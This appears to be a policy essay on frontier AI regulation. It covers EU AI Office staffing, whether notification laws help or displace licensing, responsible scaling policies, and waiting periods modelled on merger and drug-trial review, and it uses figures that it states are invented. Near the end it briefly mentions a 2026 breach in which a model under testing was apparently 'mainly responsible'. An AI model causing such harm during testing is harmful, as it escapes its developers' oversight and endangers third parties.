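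The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the office's enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. One set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than thirty companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Officials will need technical judgement to assess the answers on security and evaluations, and still more if they use the office's power to test models themselves. Taking in information this way could build officials' skill, but it depends on legal powers that an information-only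 law would not include.

It also depends on having enough staff. The unit that supervises the most capable models has 36 people according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and 37 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. The whole AI Office has about 145 staff, according to a Commission official quoted in Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which says supervision of the top models is expected to need more than 150 people. Hiring is slow because EU salaries cannot compete with industry pay. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people, but these may be the existing unit, which is about the same size. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also supports the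 office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team to 160 by 2030.

Britain, by contrast, has no law requiring developers to notify anyone about advanced models. In 2023 its government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests these models by agreement with the companies. According to the Associated Press, the institute's American equivalent receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

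| Body | Basis for its work | Size | Receives compulsory notices about frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | About 145 staff, of whom 35 to 37 supervise the most capable models | Yes |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Executive decisions | $10 million a year | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision and agreements with companies | Roughly $80 million a year | No |

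Three bodies are too few to establish a general rule, and a budget is hard to compare with a headcount. But Britain shows that a government can build expertise without a notification law if it pays for that expertise, and the EU shows that a detailed law can take effect before the office enforcing it has the people it needs. A law may still help in another way, because developers can withdraw from an agreement when testing becomes inconvenient but can't withdraw from a statutory duty.

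### Whether the capacity lasts

The American centre's expertise depends on a president's decisions. The centre began under President Biden as a division of the Commerce Department, and companies shared details of their models with it voluntarily. It survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which ended the compulsory reports. The Trump administration kept it, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and more recently under its present name.

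In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director, and other staff have left. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November staff were reporting informally to an office there, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

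So the organisation outlived the notification duty, but much of what would make it useful to a future licensing agency was lost or weakened. Experienced people left, and the published record stopped. Congress could make the centre more secure. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

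A statute does not guarantee a well-run office either. According to tportal, the EU unit for the most capable models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, most of the period in which it was preparing to enforce the Act. Its present head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. Still, a change of government in one member state cannot quickly cancel the unit's legal tasks. New York's office has a similar advantage because the law requires the companies it supervises to fund it.

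### Whether a later licence would cost less and be better aimed

Belfield gives two reasons to expect licensing to be a small burden. Only a few companies can afford a frontier run, and each does so once or twice a year, so a regulator would have few applications to read. The companies already assess risks before spending so much money, and sending the assessment to a regulator would add little to their work. A notification law could reduce the burden further, because the agency would already have each company's security plans and past test results when the first application arrived.

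Paperwork is probably the smaller part of the burden, though, because a licence also requires an agreed standard that the applicant must meet. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no robust, comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed, and collecting compute figures will not produce one. Reports on safety practices could help more. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored fourteen major developers on transparency in 2024. The average score was 47 per cent for information about risks and only 31 per cent for information about what the companies did to reduce them. Officials who could compare the companies' safety measures would have a better idea of what to require of everyone. They might also conclude that the companies were already doing enough and that a licence was unnecessary.

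It is less certain that an early law makes a later one better targeted. European legislators added rules for models to their rules for systems but kept the old definition of a serious incident, so the reporting duty may miss a cyberattack by a model. A licensing law built on a notification law could inherit its faults in the same way. If the notification law covers only models above 10^26 FLOP, a later licensing bill would probably start from that figure and miss the same smaller models. Bommasani and colleagues think early choices of this kind can make policy hard to change later, and they advise lawmakers to provide from the start for changing the threshold or the measure itself. LawAI would require developers to report incidents involving any of their foundation models, whatever the size.

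Anderljung and colleagues, however, note in their discussion of licences that a regulator with power over model development would also see more of it and could adapt the rules faster. A licensing agency learns too, because applicants must give it information. Notification is particularly useful as a way to learn when legislators will not accept licensing or fear making a mistake they cannot undo.

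### What it is worth to keep the choice open

Economists have a theory about mistakes of that sort. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined choices such as whether to develop a natural area. If a government dams a valley and later learns that the valley was worth more undisturbed, it can't restore it. If it waits and learns that the dam was the better choice, it can still build it. Waiting therefore has an extra value, now known as option value or quasi-option value, because the government can use what it learns later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, showed that planners who treat the average of an uncertain future as if it were certain will make irreversible commitments too often.

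Supporters of notification can apply the same reasoning to a licensing law. In an invented example, legislators think there is a 20 per cent chance that frontier models are dangerous enough to justify a licence. If they are, a licence would bring a net benefit of $100 billion. If they aren't, it would cost $20 billion in delayed products and weaker competition, and the agency and its rules would be hard to abolish. Licensing today is then worth 0.2 × $100 billion − 0.8 × $20 billion, or $4 billion on average. If legislators instead require notices and license only when the notices show danger, they avoid the cost of a needless licence, and the average value rises to 0.2 × $100 billion, or $20 billion. The option to wait is worth the difference, $16 billion.

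The result depends on the generous assumptions that notices always reveal the danger and that no harm happens while legislators wait. Suppose notices reveal the danger only half the time, and that by the time a licence is in place it can prevent only a quarter of the harm. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $25 billion, or $2.5 billion, and licensing today would have been better. In the basic theory, information arrives as time passes, but here a notification law has to produce it, so the gaps in incident reporting matter a great deal to this argument.

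Supporters of notification treat licensing as the equivalent of the dam, because a licensing regime would be hard to repeal. But publishing a dangerous model's weights is harder to undo than any statute. Anderljung and colleagues recall that Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, yet within a week people had posted them on several websites. Someone who regards such a release as the irreversible step can use Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to argue for a licence now, since it keeps open the choice of releasing the model later. The theory supports notification first only if waiting does little harm. The amount of harm depends on how soon models become dangerous, which the notices are supposed to help officials find out.

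### What a notice is worth without power

The value of a notice for a single training run can be broken into five factors:

value = chance that the run is dangerous × chance that the notice reveals it × chance that officials act in time × chance that they have the power and the will to act × harm avoided

Take Larkmoor, the fictional developer, and suppose that there is a 2 per cent chance that its run will lead to $100 billion of harm. All the figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter here. The average harm is $2 billion. If the notice reveals the danger half the time, officials have a chance to prevent $1 billion of it. Under an information-only law, suppose they manage to act in time in 30 per cent of those cases, and have the power and will to stop the run in 20 per cent of the cases where they are in time. The notice is then worth:

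0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × $100 billion = $60 million

That is 3 per cent of the average harm. Now give officials a waiting period and a power to refuse, so that they act in time in 90 per cent of cases and have the power and will to stop the run in 80 per cent:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $100 billion = $720 million

The value rises twelvefold although the notice contains the same information. If legislators instead perfected only the reporting form, so that it always revealed the danger, the value would only double, to $120 million. More time alone would raise it to $180 million, and more power and will alone would raise it to $240 million. Because the factors multiply, a weak one limits what the others can achieve, and two of them are weak in a law without power.

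A regulator can also have the power to act without the will to use it. The Commission can restrict a model in Europe, but Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament quoted by Dagens PS, sees a risk that the Trump administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Political will can also change quickly. In the November 2026 midterm elections Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It is unclear what Congress will do about AI, but an election result like this affects the fourth factor more than several years of quarterly reports.

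The formula favours strong powers by treating the factors as independent, although a company that fears a veto may write a less candid notice. If this cut the chance that the notice reveals the danger from 50 to 25 per cent, the stronger law would be worth $360 million, still six times as much as the weaker one. The formula also leaves out the benefits a notice may bring without any order from the state. Larkmoor might discover a problem while preparing its report and fix it, or change its plans after a call from a worried official.

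It also leaves out the law's effect on the chance of gaining stronger powers later, which can matter more than anything a notice does for one run. Suppose that without a notification law there is a 30 per cent chance that the government will gain those powers within ten years. The expected value of its powers over a run at the end of that time is then 0.3 × $720 million, or $216 million. If a notification law raises the chance to 40 per cent, the figure becomes 0.4 × $720 million + 0.6 × $60 million, or $324 million. If the law lowers the chance to 20 per cent, because legislators believe they have already dealt with the problem, the figure is $192 million, and the government would have done better without the law.

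## The argument that notification takes the place of licensing

In the figures above, a government without a notification law had a 30 per cent chance of gaining the power to refuse a training run within ten years. Because notices are useful in the meantime, a government is better off with a notification law as long as that chance stays above the break-even point of just under 24 per cent. On these figures, a supporter of licensing should oppose a notification law only if it removes more than a fifth of the original chance.

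Notification might take the place of licensing in four ways. The public may worry less because AI looks supervised. Legislators and companies may treat the law as a deal that settles the issue. Companies may learn to meet the requirement by filing documents and change nothing else. A weak federal law may also override stronger state laws.

### When the activity looks supervised

Suppose a newspaper reports that Larkmoor's new model might help terrorists, and adds that the company is on New York's register of frontier developers. Some readers will wrongly assume both that an official has examined the model and that the official could have stopped it. These readers will be less alarmed, and fewer of them will ask their representatives for a licensing law.

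The best evidence that a light policy can reduce support for a heavier one comes from climate policy. A carbon tax, which charges people for the carbon dioxide they cause, is effective but unpopular because it costs consumers money. A nudge steers people without charging them or forbidding anything. For example, the government could require electricity companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan that they are free to leave. Some economists feared that nudges would weaken support for taxes, but Richard Thaler, who helped to make nudges popular, objected that the only reference he had seen for this fear was a newspaper opinion piece. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* (2019) that his remark prompted them to test whether nudges have this effect.

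In the first of six experiments, 201 people recruited online imagined themselves as policymakers. About half could either adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton or do nothing, and 70 per cent of them adopted the tax. The rest could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent of them chose the tax, with or without the nudge.

The later experiments varied the people, the policies and the order of the questions. Some participants decided about the tax before they heard about the nudge, and others decided about the nudge first.

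| Comparison | Participants | Support for the heavier policy alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat of the first experiment | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs to consumers spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, with a green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, with a retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
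| Carbon tax, order of questions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Larger social security programme, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Larger social security programme, same graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, last experiment, order varied | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support fell in all nine comparisons in which the nudge addressed the same problem as the heavier policy. Four of those falls were not statistically significant, but pooling the climate experiments gives a clear, modest effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. The retirement nudge made no difference to support for the carbon tax, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also appeared among the policy school's graduates who had held jobs that influenced public policy, who made up more than half of that group.

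The last experiment also tested two remedies. When the researchers told participants that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax was 72 per cent, against 60 per cent without this information. It was 73 per cent when they pointed out that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither remedy reduced support for the nudge. If notification works the same way, people who understood that an information-only law doesn't let officials stop anything might want licensing as much as before. But neither the politicians who pass such a law nor the companies it covers have much reason to advertise its limits.

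Measures that companies adopt themselves can have a similar effect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A notification law would share that feature, because it binds every company above its threshold.

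*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies in which announcements that companies had changed their practices could increase support for laws requiring those practices, though the effect depended on people's political views. One explanation is that the announcements make people notice a problem that needs regulation. The finding is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Malhotra and colleagues, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what some companies were already doing, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about tougher rules. People may want the law to make every company match the better ones and then lose interest in going further. If the same holds for AI, voluntary safety reports would help bring about compulsory reports but make licences less likely.

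Notification could also raise concern, which a default electricity plan is unlikely to do. Officials who receive incident reports may publish some of what they learn, and a run of alarming incidents could persuade people that reporting is not enough. How far this offsets the reassurance depends on how much the public learns about the incidents. California and New York will release only anonymised information, so the public will hear that supervision exists more often than it hears what the supervisors found.

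### When the law becomes a settlement

Reporting laws can also block licensing without misleading anyone. Campaigning for a law takes money and effort, and people will do it only if they expect to gain enough. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which companies exploit this. The companies choose how much to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether demanding more through politics is worth the money and effort.

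Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict law would be worth $100 million to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them $30 million. If companies do nothing, consumers campaign and come out $70 million ahead. But if companies voluntarily adopt safeguards worth $71 million to consumers, a campaign can win only the remaining $29 million, which is less than it costs. Consumers then don't campaign, and are $1 million better off than if they had. If a campaign would cost $80 million, because consumers are scattered and badly organised, companies need to offer only $21 million. Under this model, voluntary restraint should be weakest where the public finds it hardest to organise.

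Maxwell and colleagues used releases of toxic chemicals to test whether companies respond to political threats. They treated growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to reduce their releases. The finding supports the first half of the theory, but it doesn't show that the reductions prevented any law. Companies may also have had other reasons to pollute less. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, considers one such reason, that pollution is a symptom of waste, so cutting it also cuts costs.

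A restraint can matter even if it only delays a law. In a later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* treats regulation, self-regulation and consumer boycotts as moves in a contest over time. In this model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also leads to delays. Frontier AI changes so quickly that a delay of a few years could cover several generations of models.

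A notification law gives the public much less than the safeguards in these models. In the earlier calculation, a notice under an information-only law was worth a twelfth as much as one backed by a waiting period and a power to refuse. Someone who knew this would have almost as much reason as before to campaign for the remaining eleven-twelfths. In this framework, notification prevents licensing only if campaigning is very expensive or people overrate what notification does for them. The second condition is the false reassurance that Hagmann and colleagues tried to correct.

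Passing a law is also hard for legislators. A bill needs hearings, votes and a governor or president willing to sign it, and sponsors often give up its strictest parts to get it through, as New York's lawmakers did with the ban in the first version of the RAISE Act. Afterwards, opponents of any new proposal can say that the state has only just dealt with AI and should wait to see how the law works.

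Bakan (2015) sees a similar replacement in the history of corporate regulation. He writes that law's protective role began to diminish in the 1980s and that voluntary private regimes "emerged in its place". But a political turn against regulation could have caused both changes, in which case the private regimes filled a gap they had not caused.

A settlement also displaces a licence only if a licence could have passed. If the votes never existed, sponsors gave up nothing by accepting a reporting duty. The settlement doesn't bind later legislatures, and in New York it is already under pressure. Governor Hochul has raised the idea of a compulsory kill switch before the RAISE Act has taken effect.

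### When compliance becomes paperwork

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that laws against discrimination left it unclear what employers had to do, and that many employers responded by writing anti-discrimination rules and opening offices to handle complaints. These measures showed attention to the law, whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted. In *Working Law* (2016), she added that judges came to accept such rules and offices as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to write the law that bound them.

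AI laws give companies even more room to do this. Under SB 53, Larkmoor writes the framework it must follow and can revise it later, so a lawyer checking its compliance would compare its conduct with its own text. If Larkmoor files every report on time, its lobbyists can show legislators a perfect compliance record and ask why it needs a licence. A notification law can therefore block licensing even if the reports have no effect on safety.

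In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider examined duties to inform people about matters such as loans and medical treatment. Most people don't read the forms, they argue, and many who do can't use them to make a better decision. Legislators keep passing laws of this kind anyway, because such laws seem to address a problem, cost the treasury little and provoke less opposition than a prohibition.

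Their criticism applies only partly to frontier AI. A borrower has to understand a mortgage form alone, in an afternoon, among many other forms. Larkmoor's reports go to a government office that exists to read them, and journalists, rival companies and university researchers can study whatever the company publishes. The office may have too few trained readers, but that is a separate problem that more money could solve.

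Toffel, Short and Ouellet analysed 31,915 audits of 14,922 workplaces in 43 countries, which checked whether suppliers followed the labour codes of the companies they sold to. Suppliers complied best in countries that had made binding commitments to protect workers' rights and that had a free press and active campaign groups. These countries differ from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot prove that binding law made the codes work. It does suggest that private rules and public law can support each other, and that companies are most likely to comply only on paper where nobody outside the company can check.

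Notification may also fail as a defence against licensing when companies most need it. If a model causes serious harm after its developer has filed every required document, supporters of licensing can cite the developer's compliance as evidence that notification is not enough.

### When a weak federal law overrides stronger state laws

If Congress passes a reporting duty and forbids the states to regulate frontier models, stricter state laws lose their force even if the public still wants them. California's SB 53 already restricts the state's cities and counties in this way. Two federal proposals, the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, contain clauses that would preempt state laws.

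No state licenses frontier models today, but preemption would remove places where licensing might first appear. New York has an office, a register and active proposals for stronger powers, and any of these could lead to an approval requirement before Congress was ready to adopt one. Other states could then copy New York, as New York copied California.

Preemption and notification are separate choices, but the bargain needed to pass them connects the two. Congress could pass a reporting law that sets a minimum and lets states go further, as many federal environmental laws do, or it could preempt state laws and require nothing from companies. But members who would reject a ban on state laws by itself may accept one paired with a federal reporting duty, because they can tell voters that they replaced many rules with one. When that happens, the notification law is part of the reason states lose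 their powers.

Preemption may also concentrate political pressure on Congress. After an accident, governors could no longer respond with state laws, and companies could no longer tell Congress to leave the matter to the states. Whether this makes a federal licence more likely depends on how soon a serious accident happens and who controls Congress at the time.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a law that requires companies to notify a government. Malhotra and colleagues, and Dana and Nadler, studied voluntary actions by companies. Hagmann and colleagues studied government policies, which are closer to a notification law, but their nudge was meant to reduce emissions directly, whereas a notification duty gives officials information they may or may not use. Maxwell and colleagues tested how companies responded to political pressure, but their data provide little evidence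 of what legislators did next.

The difference between a voluntary programme and compulsory notification could change the direction of the effect as well as its size. A voluntary programme suggests that companies can manage without the state, whereas compulsory notification establishes that the state has a legitimate interest in the activity and creates officials who may later ask for more powers. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes of participants reading about a policy, so they could not capture any effects of years of reports, budgets and accidents.

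The percentages in these experiments also don't give the chance that a law will pass. Seven in ten participants in the first carbon tax experiment supported a tax that the United States has never adopted nationally. The 15-point fall in that experiment therefore doesn't show how much a notification law would reduce the chance of a licensing law, and it can't be compared with the break-even figure of one-fifth. The experiments make the first mechanism plausible, but they don't show how much it matters for AI.

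A survey experiment could test this more directly at little cost. Researchers could randomly split several thousand people into three groups, describe a frontier model to them, and ask whether developers should need a licence. They would tell the first group nothing about existing law, the second that developers must notify the government, and the third that developers must notify the government but may proceed even if it objects. They could then describe a serious accident and ask again. If support for licensing were lower only in the second group, false reassurance would be the cause. The second round of answers would show whether the effect lasts after an accident, when it matters most. It would also help to test legislators, since they decide whether to require licences.

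### The dispute over company scaling policies

People working on AI have come closest to this argument in a 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. ARC Evals, the evaluations team of a nonprofit research centre, defines these policies in *Responsible scaling practices*. In an RSP, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying its systems or making them more capable until the protections improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023.

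Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped to draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Campaigners were then calling for a pause in AI development, and he thought their demand lacked a coherent policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should press companies to write that condition into their policies. He did not think company policies were enough. When a critic commented on the post that he would be more sympathetic if supporters of RSPs also endorsed measures such as a moratorium or a licensing regime, Hubinger replied that he agreed.

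Paul Christiano, who founded the centre to which ARC Evals belonged, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because not every company would adopt them and nobody would oversee them adequately. But he expected them to make regulation easier by showing legislators what companies already did, helping to legitimise the idea that serious precautions may be necessary, and building up the procedures and experience that regulators would need. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He also said that he was not an expert on policy and was relying partly on people who were.

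Siméon Campos, who runs an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, expected the opposite. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), he compared the policies with the international risk management standard ISO/IEC 31000 and found them weaker. He accused their promoters of "overselling and underdelivering" and objected to the word "responsible" because it suggests that scaling under such a policy is safe. Campos proposed calling them "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating at the start of each one what it is and is not. His proposal resembles the remedy in the last carbon tax experiment, in which people supported the tax after all once they learned how little the nudge would achieve.

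The critics feared that officials would be misled. One of them, commenting on Hubinger's post, worried that the policies would look adequate to governments without being adequate, which would be worse than if they were obviously weak. Hubinger said he shared the worry and that good policies would take advocacy. Both sides thought voluntary promises were insufficient and wanted governments to act. They disagreed about what legislators would conclude from a company's promise, a factual question neither had tested.

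Later events partly support both sides. Company policies did become a model for legislation, as Christiano expected. The European Code of Practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all rely on a framework that the company writes. But legislators left out the part that Hubinger had presented as a pause. None of these measures makes a company pause at a capability level set by the government, and none gives an official the right to refuse a model. This fits the pattern that the findings of Dana and Nadler and of Malhotra and colleagues together suggest, in which voluntary practice becomes compulsory but regulation goes no further.

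Anthropic also removed the pause from its policy in stages. A later commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* notes that the first version did not accept other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for building one. The second said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of RSPs, said in an interview quoted in the same comment thread that a promise to pause whatever others did "was never the intent".

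The withdrawal shows that a company can drop a voluntary pledge when competition makes it a disadvantage, so it was a mistake to treat the pledge as a substitute for law. Christiano had already made this point, and Campos's complaint about false assurance looks stronger than it did in 2023. It is still unclear whether the policies advanced or delayed legislation, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them. The withdrawal might even help the case for licensing, because legislators can cite it as proof that companies will not restrain themselves.

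It is also weak evidence of how a statutory duty would fare, since a company cannot end a legal duty by rewriting a document. SB 53 is a mixed case because it requires companies to have frameworks but lets them revise those frameworks.

### People who want notification to be the end point

Some people would welcome notification as a replacement for licensing. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting who may build powerful AI, most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect such restrictions to become harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and training a given model gets cheaper. They also argue that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that a single flaw or takeover could affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient to failures, and they support gathering more evidence about how people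 use AI and what goes wrong. This approach is compatible with a duty to report incidents but not with a licence requirement for training.

They worry about concentration partly because the same licensing cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If getting a licence costs $10 million a year in staff and tests, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 2 per cent for one with $500 million. A new company with no revenue has to raise the money before it can sell anything. Delay also hurts it more, because it must pay its engineers while it waits and has no older product bringing in revenue.

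Supporters of licensing reply that a new company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford the application. This holds for the largest runs today, but less so over time if the compute threshold stays fixed, because ordinary companies will eventually cross it. An information-only duty has the same problem, with smaller consequences. Guha and colleagues raise the objection about small companies against costly disclosure rules too, so their argument supports the case against licensing better than the case for notification.

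Licensing also raises a concern about regulatory capture. Companies have a strong reason to influence an agency that can refuse them permission, and established companies gain whenever it keeps a competitor out. Officials may have to get much of their technical expertise from those same companies. Companies have less reason to influence an office that only receives reports, but they can still press it to accept vague ones, and a legislature that relies on those reports may end up with the view of the industry that companies want it to have. A critic replying to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* made a similar charge against scaling policies, saying that Anthropic was lobbying governments to impose a framework it had devised.

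Licensing may also slow useful work more than necessary. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster will face hearings and perhaps lose her job. If she holds back a model that would have sped up medical research, the patients it would have helped may never know, so she has more reason to delay. Governments have relaxed some approval schemes for similar reasons. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech may also limit the government's power to require a licence to publish a model.

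Those who favour notification without licensing still need a plan for when a report reveals a serious danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on downstream defences, such as repairing vulnerable software before attackers exploit it. A government could also add a stop order, and ordinary models would still need no permission. Both approaches assume that there is time to act after the warning. Once a company has published a model's weights, a stop order comes too late, leaving only the defences, which would have to work against everyone who has a copy.

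## The missing waiting period between notice and action

The date of a notice matters as much as its contents, because officials can respond to a warning only if it reaches them in time. A full account of a dangerous model does little good if it arrives the day after the developer publishes the weights, whereas a two-line notice three months earlier lets an official ask for more detail. No AI law in force makes a developer wait after filing a notice. American law has long required such waits in other fields, including before large mergers and the first human trials of a new drug.

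### Mergers and drug trials

Until the 1970s, companies could complete a merger before the government reviewed it, and the government had to go to court to undo it. After two gas pipeline companies merged in 1957, the litigation lasted seventeen years. Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976 to avoid such cases. Companies planning a merger above a certain value ($126.4 million in 2025) must now generally notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it.

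If neither agency acts in that time, the companies may merge. An agency with doubts can issue a second request for internal documents, sales data and answers to detailed questions. The merger then stays on hold until both companies have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. Gathering the material often takes months, so the length of the wait depends partly on how quickly the companies do it.

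Even then, the agency can block the merger only by persuading a court that the deal threatens competition. If it doesn't sue, the companies can go ahead. In fiscal year 2023 companies notified the agencies of about 1,800 mergers. The agencies issued second requests for 37 of them, or about 2 per cent. They challenged 28 mergers that year, counting those that the companies changed or abandoned under pressure.

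The Act is fifty years old and has not turned into a licensing law. One likely reason is that the agencies could already sue to stop harmful mergers when Congress passed it. The notice and the waiting period let them sue before a merger closed, so they had less need for a new power.

Drug trials follow a stricter rule. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must send the FDA an investigational new drug application, with the results of animal tests, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can do so if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk.

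The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, without going to court, and must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered all the FDA's concerns, the agency has 30 days to respond. If it misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold until the agency allows it to start. The scheme therefore works as tacit approval for most trials and as a licence for those put on hold. A review found that the FDA's drug centre put on hold about 9 per cent of the roughly 1,400 new applications it received in fiscal year 2013. The agency can also halt a trial that has already begun, and selling the drug requires a separate approval.

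### How much time a notice needs

A notice gives the government a chance to stop an activity only if:

time from notice to activity ≥ review time + time needed to issue an order

Review time covers reading the file, asking questions, running tests and reaching a decision. The time for an order covers drafting it, hearing the company's objections and getting a minister or judge to sign it.

Suppose Larkmoor finishes training a model on day 0. It notifies the government on day 14, starts using the model for its own work on day 60 and releases it to the public on day 90. Officials need 45 days for the review and 30 for an order, or 75 in all.

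| Activity | Day of notice | Day the activity starts | Time available | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 14 | 60 | 46 days | 75 days | 29 days short |
| Release | 14 | 90 | 76 days | 75 days | One day to spare |
| Release, if Larkmoor files on release day | 90 | 90 | None | 75 days | 75 days short |

A report filed on release day comes too late for officials to prevent the release, however quickly they work. The transparency reports required in California and New York can arrive that late, and so can the model reports under the European code. Officials may still restrict the model afterwards if they have the power.

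The notice on day 14 gives officials barely enough time. If an analyst falls ill for two days, or Larkmoor brings the release forward to day 88, the order comes too late. Without a waiting period, Larkmoor can leave officials short of time by acting sooner. A 75-day wait after notice would prevent this. It would end on day 89, so the release could go ahead as planned, but internal use would start 29 days late.

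Officials could also act before internal use begins if they got the notice earlier, but it would have to arrive 15 days before training ended, when they could examine only an intermediate copy of the model. Alternatively, the law could shorten the time needed for an order. If officials could impose an interim hold in one day, as the FDA can by telephone, they would need 46 days in total, which is exactly the time available. In this example, a one-day hold helps as much as getting the notice 29 days earlier.

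The formula assumes that the notice contains enough information for the review to begin. An EU notice often arrives before training, but it only has to show that the model will cross the compute threshold, so officials may have plenty of time but little to review. A legislature that adds a waiting period can address this by starting the period only when the file is complete, as the merger agencies already do.

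### Where the wait should fall

A law could make developers wait before training, before internal use or before release. Each choice gives officials different evidence and covers different dangers.

| Wait before | What officials can examine | Dangers the wait can cover | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The size of the run, the data, the security plan and the planned tests | Poor protection of weights, unsafe test arrangements, a run too risky to start | Capabilities that appear during training |
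| Internal use | A trained model and its test results | Harm from the company's own use, as well as later release | Theft or accidents during training and testing |
| Release | The same, plus experience from internal use | Misuse by the public, irreversible publication of weights | Everything that happens inside the company first |

Waiting before training is cheap if the company files while it is still assembling data and chips. The wait can be expensive if the chips are already running and the company has no other work for them. At a hypothetical $2 million a day, 30 idle days would cost $60 million. In either case, the review could cover only the plan, since there would be no model yet.

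A wait before release gives officials the best evidence, but it can come too late. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing, and OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible, so a wait before release would not have applied. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes bills that legislators from both parties have proposed, particularly since that incident.

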